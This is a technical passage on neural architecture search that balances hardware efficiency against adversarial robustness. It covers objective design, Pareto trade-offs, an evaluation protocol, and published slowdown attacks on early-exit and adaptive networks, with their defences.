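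## What a joint objective has to specify

A network can cope with noisy memory and still fail under attack, so anyone who wants an efficient and robust network has to say which costs and which disturbances count. Gambella and colleagues give the general problem, which in the notation used earlier is

$$\min_{a}\; G\big(\text{Acc}(a),\, C_1(a),\dots,C_N(a),\, R_1(a),\dots,R_M(a)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad \text{Acc}(a)>\bar{A},\quad C_i(a)<\bar{C}_i,\quad R_j(a)>\bar{R}_j .$$

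As before, $\text{Acc}(a)$ is clean accuracy, and each $C_i$ measures the use of a hardware resource, such as memory or time. The product usually sets the upper limit $\bar{C}_i$. For example, a chip has a fixed amount of memory, and a camera that delivers 30 frames a second leaves at most 33 milliseconds to process each frame. Each $R_j$ is accuracy under one kind of disturbance at one intensity, with its own lower limit $\bar{R}_j$. $G$ again sets the trade-off between the terms among networks that satisfy every limit.

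Some of the limits may be redundant. A trained network's robust accuracy cannot exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the image unchanged. A floor of 50% on robust accuracy therefore makes a floor of 45% on clean accuracy unnecessary. This holds only if both figures come from the same weights. A search that took clean accuracy from normal training and robust accuracy from adversarial training would score a combination that no single trained network has.

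### What the formula leaves open

A joint objective that sets a minimum robust accuracy must also specify a threat model. The most important part is the perturbation budget. *RoHNAS* reports 86% robust accuracy, but at about a hundredth of the usual budget. The threat model should also state what the attacker knows. Attackers can often extract the weights of a network that runs on phones, so it is sensible to assume they know everything about it.

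The formula also omits the training recipe. Ning and colleagues include it in their own statement of the problem. Leaving out the step that widens each design to the target size, the score they want to maximise is

$$r(a)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon} S\big(x',y;\,a,\,w^*(a)\big)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the reward for a correct answer and $w^*(a)$ stands for the weights that adversarial training produces. An attacker therefore appears twice, once lowering the score on validation images and once raising the loss during training. If a team replaces the training loss with another, such as TRADES, $w^*(a)$ changes and so does the score of every architecture. Published figures for WideResNet-28-10 differ by almost nine points for this reason.

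A joint objective has to specify the device used to measure hardware efficiency, along with the compiler, the numerical precision and the number of images processed at once. Gambella and colleagues make dependence on the real hardware the first of twelve requirements they call the "labours of HERCULES". Robustness should be measured on the same version of the network. If a phone will run a network with 8-bit weights, the team has to test the 8-bit network with attacks that can handle rounding.

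Gambella and colleagues recommend a separate robustness term for each source of disturbance. An average could hide a weakness, since a network with 30% accuracy under attack and 90% under device noise has the same average as one with 60% on both. Separate terms are less necessary when two measures rank networks almost identically, as accuracy under PGD attack and accuracy on most kinds of image corruption did in NAS-RobBench-201.

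### Three ways to choose

A researcher can solve the problem with a weighted sum, hard limits or a search for the whole Pareto front. The example here again compares ResNet-18, which has 11.17 million parameters, with WideResNet-28-10, which has 36.48 million, and assumes the five-point gap in robust accuracy that Gambella and colleagues give. It uses parameter count as a proxy for hardware efficiency, but the arithmetic would be the same for latency in milliseconds.

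A weighted sum gives each network the score $R-\lambda P$, where $P$ is the number of parameters in millions and $\lambda$ is the number of points of robust accuracy that a million parameters must earn. The larger network wins if

$$5>\lambda\,(36.48-11.17), \qquad \text{that is, if } \lambda<0.198 .$$

The choice therefore switches at about 0.2 points per million parameters, but this threshold depends on the measurement. Guo and colleagues measured a 1.8-point gap between the same two designs, which lowers the threshold to 0.07. A team using $\lambda=0.1$ would choose the large network on the first set of figures and the small one on the second.

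A hard limit of 20 million parameters rules out any larger network, whatever weight the objective gives to size. Engineers often find such limits easier to set than weights, because they know how much memory a chip has but not how many points of robustness a million parameters is worth. The drawback is that a limit treats a network just over it as worthless. A minimum for robust accuracy is also subject to measurement noise. If retraining the same design shifts its robust accuracy by half a point, a network measured at 50.1% passes a 50% minimum partly by luck.

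A weighted sum can also miss good compromises. Suppose the two networks have robust accuracies of 45% and 50%, and a hypothetical third has 25 million parameters and a robust accuracy of 47%. No network dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Robust accuracy | Score at λ = 0.1 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 11.17 | 45% | 43.9 | **42.8** | **41.6** |
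| Middle | 25 | 47% | 44.5 | 42.0 | 39.5 |
| Large | 36.48 | 50% | **46.4** | 42.7 | 39.1 |

No value of $\lambda$ makes the weighted sum select the middle network. It scores higher than the small network only when $\lambda$ is below 0.145, and higher than the large one only when $\lambda$ is above 0.261. On a graph of robustness against size, it lies below the straight line between the other two, and a weighted sum can't select a point below that line. Yet the middle network is the best of the three for a device with room for 30 million parameters, and a search with that hard limit would select it.

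Gambella and colleagues allow for this when they ask for search methods that can handle a "non-convex Pareto frontier". One remedy that keeps a single score is to weight a network's shortfall from the best value on each objective and minimise the largest of these. The best values here are 11.17 million parameters and 50%. If each extra million parameters counts as 0.25 points, the largest shortfall is 5 points for the small network, about 3.5 for the middle one and 6.3 for the large one, so the middle one has the best score.

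A full Pareto search would return all three networks and leave the choice to the engineer, who could see what improvement each extra million parameters brings. The search becomes less useful as objectives are added, because almost every network then beats each of the others on at least one of them. In each round, *RoHNAS* sorts 20 networks on four objectives and keeps ten. If the four scores were independent, about 11 of 20 random networks would be undominated, so dominance alone would eliminate too few. Energy, latency and memory tend to rise together, which makes the real number smaller, but the same problem would return if a team added separate objectives for noise, corruption and several attacks. The most practical approach is probably to set hard limits on energy, latency and memory and run a Pareto search over the remaining two or three objectives.

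### A minimum protocol

The evidence on proxies and training recipes suggests a procedure that would make a joint search believable without attacking every candidate at full strength:

1. During the search, score candidates cheaply, for example with clean accuracy or with FGSM on a supernet trained with PGD. Check the ranking against a few dozen separately trained networks from the same search space.
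2. Retrain about 20 finalists from scratch with one adversarial training recipe, using several random seeds, and test them with AutoAttack at a standard budget.
3. Measure the finalists' latency on the target device, in the form in which they will run there.
4. Widen or narrow each finalist until its latency matches that of the networks it competes with, then compare robust accuracy.
5. Include the best network from an ordinary hardware-aware search, with the same adversarial training, as a baseline.

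*RoHNAS* follows part of this procedure, and its team chose the length of the short training runs by checking how well early results correlated with later ones. Ning and colleagues almost follow the fourth step, but they match networks by operations instead of latency.

Random seeds matter because the gains are small. Suppose robust accuracy varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the upper end of what Ning and colleagues found. With three runs per design, the difference in mean accuracy between two designs has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a gain of less than about 0.8 points could easily be chance. Several published gains from joint searches are smaller than that.

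### Why the baseline matters most

Whether a joint search is worth its extra compute depends on how much it improves on an ordinary hardware-aware search followed by adversarial training. Suppose a joint search finds a network with 54.0% robust accuracy at 10 milliseconds. An ordinary search finds another with the same latency, which has almost no robust accuracy after normal training but 53.5% after adversarial training. The joint search seems to add 54 points over the normally trained version, but the robustness objective contributed only the half-point gain over the adversarially trained one.

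Comparing a searched network with a hand-designed one such as ResNet-18 has a similar flaw. The searched network may do better because its architecture is better in general, and a search without a robustness objective might also have found such an architecture.

The baseline should also get the same total compute. Based on the factor of eight estimated earlier, adversarially training a supernet the size of Once-for-All could take an extra 8,400 GPU-hours. A team could instead use that time to train the baseline longer or on more data. Training with a million generated images raised one wide ResNet's robust accuracy by about ten points. A joint search is worth the extra compute if it beats this stronger baseline by more than the variation between training runs.

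The NAS-Bench-201 tables suggest that the margin is small without a latency limit, but its size under a strict limit is unknown. A team that published the baseline alongside its joint result would show how large the margin is in its own search space.

### The proposed HERCULES benchmark

A shared benchmark would spare each team from repeating these comparisons. Gambella and colleagues sketch one, HERCULES-Bench, but it omits adversarial attacks. It also omits latency, although the first of their twelve labours is to make the measure of resource use depend on the real hardware.

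For the NAS-Bench-201 space, joining the existing robustness and latency tables would fill both gaps. The continual-learning part need not exclude existing joint methods either. The benchmark's accuracy measure is an average over $T$ successive tasks,

$$\text{Acc}_{\text{avg}}(a,T)=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{Acc}_t(a),$$

where $\text{Acc}_t$ is accuracy on task $t$ after the network has learned all $T$. With $T=1$ this is ordinary accuracy, so a method that learns a single task could still take part.

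Gambella and colleagues want the benchmark to report "joint metrics" for its three goals. A separate column for each goal would be safer than one combined score, which would hide the trade-offs and could rank a network like the middle one in the table above last for every user.

### Networks that adapt their computation

The other main proposal in *HERCULES* is to search for networks that compute less on easy inputs. A module called the Arch Adapter adds adaptive parts to an ordinary network, such as early exits, which are small classifiers attached partway through. If an exit's confidence is high enough, the network returns that exit's answer and skips the remaining layers. The search chooses the network, the positions of the exits and the confidence threshold for each. NACHOS, an existing search of this kind, found a network that reaches 72.65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 2.44 million multiply-accumulates.

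A network that skips layers or exits early saves computation only on average, and an attacker can remove that saving. The earliest such attack appears to be ILFO, which Haque and colleagues presented in 2020 against networks that skip layers. The primary source for attacks on early exits is *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020), which describes the DeepSloth attack.

DeepSloth makes every exit unsure. For a network with $K$ exits, where $F_i(x)$ is the set of class probabilities at exit $i$, the attacker looks for a small change $v$ that solves

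$$\min_{\|v\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K-1}L\big(F_i(x+v),\,\bar{y}\big),\qquad \bar{y}=\Big(\tfrac{1}{m},\dots,\tfrac{1}{m}\Big).$$

The target $\bar{y}$ gives all $m$ classes the same probability. An exit that outputs this distribution never reaches its confidence threshold, so the image passes through the whole network.

Hong and colleagues measure the damage with a score called efficacy, which is close to 1 when most images leave at the first exits and 0 when none leaves early. On CIFAR-10, DeepSloth cut the efficacy of a network based on VGG-16 from 0.77 to 0.01. It also cut accuracy from 88% to 13%, but a variant designed to preserve accuracy left it at 81% and still reduced efficacy to 0.02. A test of robust accuracy would show little wrong with that network, even though an attacker could make it use its full computation on nearly every image.

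Ordinary attacks usually don't reveal the problem. A version of PGD aimed at all the exits cut accuracy to 10% but raised efficacy to 0.85, because the network made wrong predictions with high confidence and stopped sooner. The evidence on plain PGD is less clear, since Hong and colleagues report an efficacy of 0.55 in one set of results and 0.79 in another for what seems to be the same undefended network.

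The delay can be serious when a device shares the work with a server. Hong and colleagues split a network at its first exit, so that the device classified easy images and sent the rest to the cloud. Average latency on CIFAR-10 was 0.5 milliseconds. Under attack, the device sent 96% of images to the cloud and latency rose about 22-fold, to about 11 milliseconds, roughly what it would have been with no early exit. Hong and colleagues' headline figure of 1.5 to 5 times appears to compare the added delay with the two milliseconds the attacker needs to alter each image.

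Other adaptive designs have the same weakness. Some language models stop once several consecutive exits agree, and the survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025) describes an attack called SAME that makes neighbouring exits disagree. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes DeSparsify, an attack that prevents vision transformers from discarding unimportant parts of an image. It raises their computation by 44 to 100% without changing the prediction. The paper also describes attacks on mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few specialised parts of the network and which Gambella and colleagues list among adaptive designs. A prompt of repeated tokens can send all the work to the same few parts and make one such model, Mixtral-8x7B, take about three times as long.

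### Defences and what they give up

Hong and colleagues tried adversarial training. They started from a VGG-16 trained against PGD and then trained its exits in several ways, much as Hu and colleagues had done in 2020, when they promised accuracy, robustness and efficiency together.

| Attack used to train the exits | Efficacy on clean images | Clean accuracy | Efficacy under DeepSloth | Accuracy under PGD on all exits |
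|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended network) | 0.77 | 89% | 0.01 | 10% |
| PGD | 0.61 | 72% | 0.33 | 23% |
| DeepSloth | 0.74 | 72% | 0.44 | 14% |
| Both | 0.61 | 73% | 0.33 | 23% |

Training the exits against DeepSloth preserved most of the saving on clean images but protected accuracy less well. Adding PGD to the training restored the accuracy but lost the saving again. Efficiency and robustness conflicted in this experiment, though it covered only one network on one small dataset.

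Adversarial training seems to work even less well for text. *BERT Lost Patience Won't Be Robust to Adversarial Slowdown* (2023) describes an attack that swaps words until a language model bypasses its early exits. According to Gu, Gao and colleagues, adversarial training failed against such attacks, and cleaning up the input first, for instance with a conversational model, was more effective. Using a second model this way adds computation, which early exits are meant to reduce.

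Gu, Gao and colleagues favour limiting the amount of work a system does. A system can cap how many objects, tokens or requests enter a computationally heavy stage without having to recognise an attack. The limit has to apply before that stage, because discarding surplus results afterwards saves no work.

Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *GateDrain*, tested such a limit on a small network that sends uncertain images to a large one in the cloud. The small network takes 1.3 milliseconds and the large one 27.4. With the usual budget of 8/255, their attack raised the share of images sent to the cloud from 46.3% to 99.9%. In their main case, 50 images arrive each second and the cloud can process about 36.5. Normally it receives about 23. If half the images come from an attacker, it receives

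$$50\times(0.5\times0.46+0.5\times1)=36.5,$$

which is exactly its capacity, and a queue forms. The delay that only the slowest 1% of ordinary users' requests exceeded became about ten times as long, although the attacker had sent no extra images.

Their defence gives each source an allowance of cloud requests and reserves some capacity for logged-in users. When a source exceeds its allowance, the system returns the small network's answer. An attacker with many identities can get around individual allowances, so the defence can also limit all anonymous traffic together. Honest anonymous users then get less accurate answers too when that limit is reached. The team tested 12 ways of filtering the images as an alternative, but attacks adapted to the filters defeated them.

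Early exits can also leak information. *Weaponizing the Exit* (2026) shows that someone who times the answers can work out which exit an input took and use that to learn about private data. Choosing exits at random or adding dummy computation weakens the attack but also reduces the speed-up. Making every input take equally long would prevent this leak but remove the speed advantage entirely.

For a search that includes adaptive networks, these attacks add a term to the objective. Besides the average cost on ordinary images, it needs the cost under attack,

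$$C_{\text{adv}}(a)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon}C(a,x')\Big],$$

where $C(a,x')$ is the cost of processing the image $x'$. For a network that does the same work on every input, this equals the ordinary cost. The term could easily change the winner. A fixed network that takes 5 milliseconds looks ten times slower than the split network in Hong and colleagues' experiment, but under attack it would be more than twice as fast. Gambella and colleagues make adaptivity the core of their framework and do not discuss slowdown attacks.

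### The case for leaving security to training and system design

Some engineers would object that none of this belongs in architecture search. They would say a team should search for the fastest accurate network, make it robust through training and use the surrounding system to contain the remaining attacks. *GateDrain* partly supports this view. Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues treat robust predictions and limits on resource use as different questions, and their defence works without changing the network.

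System design also determines how much harm an attack does. Gu, Gao and colleagues point out that a slower model may be harmless in a system with time to spare but disastrous in one with a tight deadline. The outcome depends on queues, time limits and what the system does when an answer arrives late. A search that scores one network at a time cannot measure these. Protection against model theft on phones likewise comes mostly from secure areas of the processor.

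For networks that do a fixed amount of work, there is a strong case for designing the architecture for hardware efficiency and leaving robustness to training. Changes in training have affected robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 more than changes in architecture have, and a training recipe can be updated after the hardware team has settled on a design. But architecture still affects robustness. With the same training and roughly equal arithmetic, the reshaped residual networks of Huang, Lu and colleagues gained about three points of accuracy under AutoAttack. A team that never compared robust accuracy between shapes would probably have missed that gain.

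The argument is weaker for adaptive networks, because the search sets where the exits go and how much confidence each requires, and these choices determine how much extra computation an attacker can cause. Training recovered only part of the saving in Hong and colleagues' experiment, and limits in the surrounding system protect some users by giving others worse answers. A search that at least measured computation under attack could reject the most exposed designs before anyone had to build defences around them.
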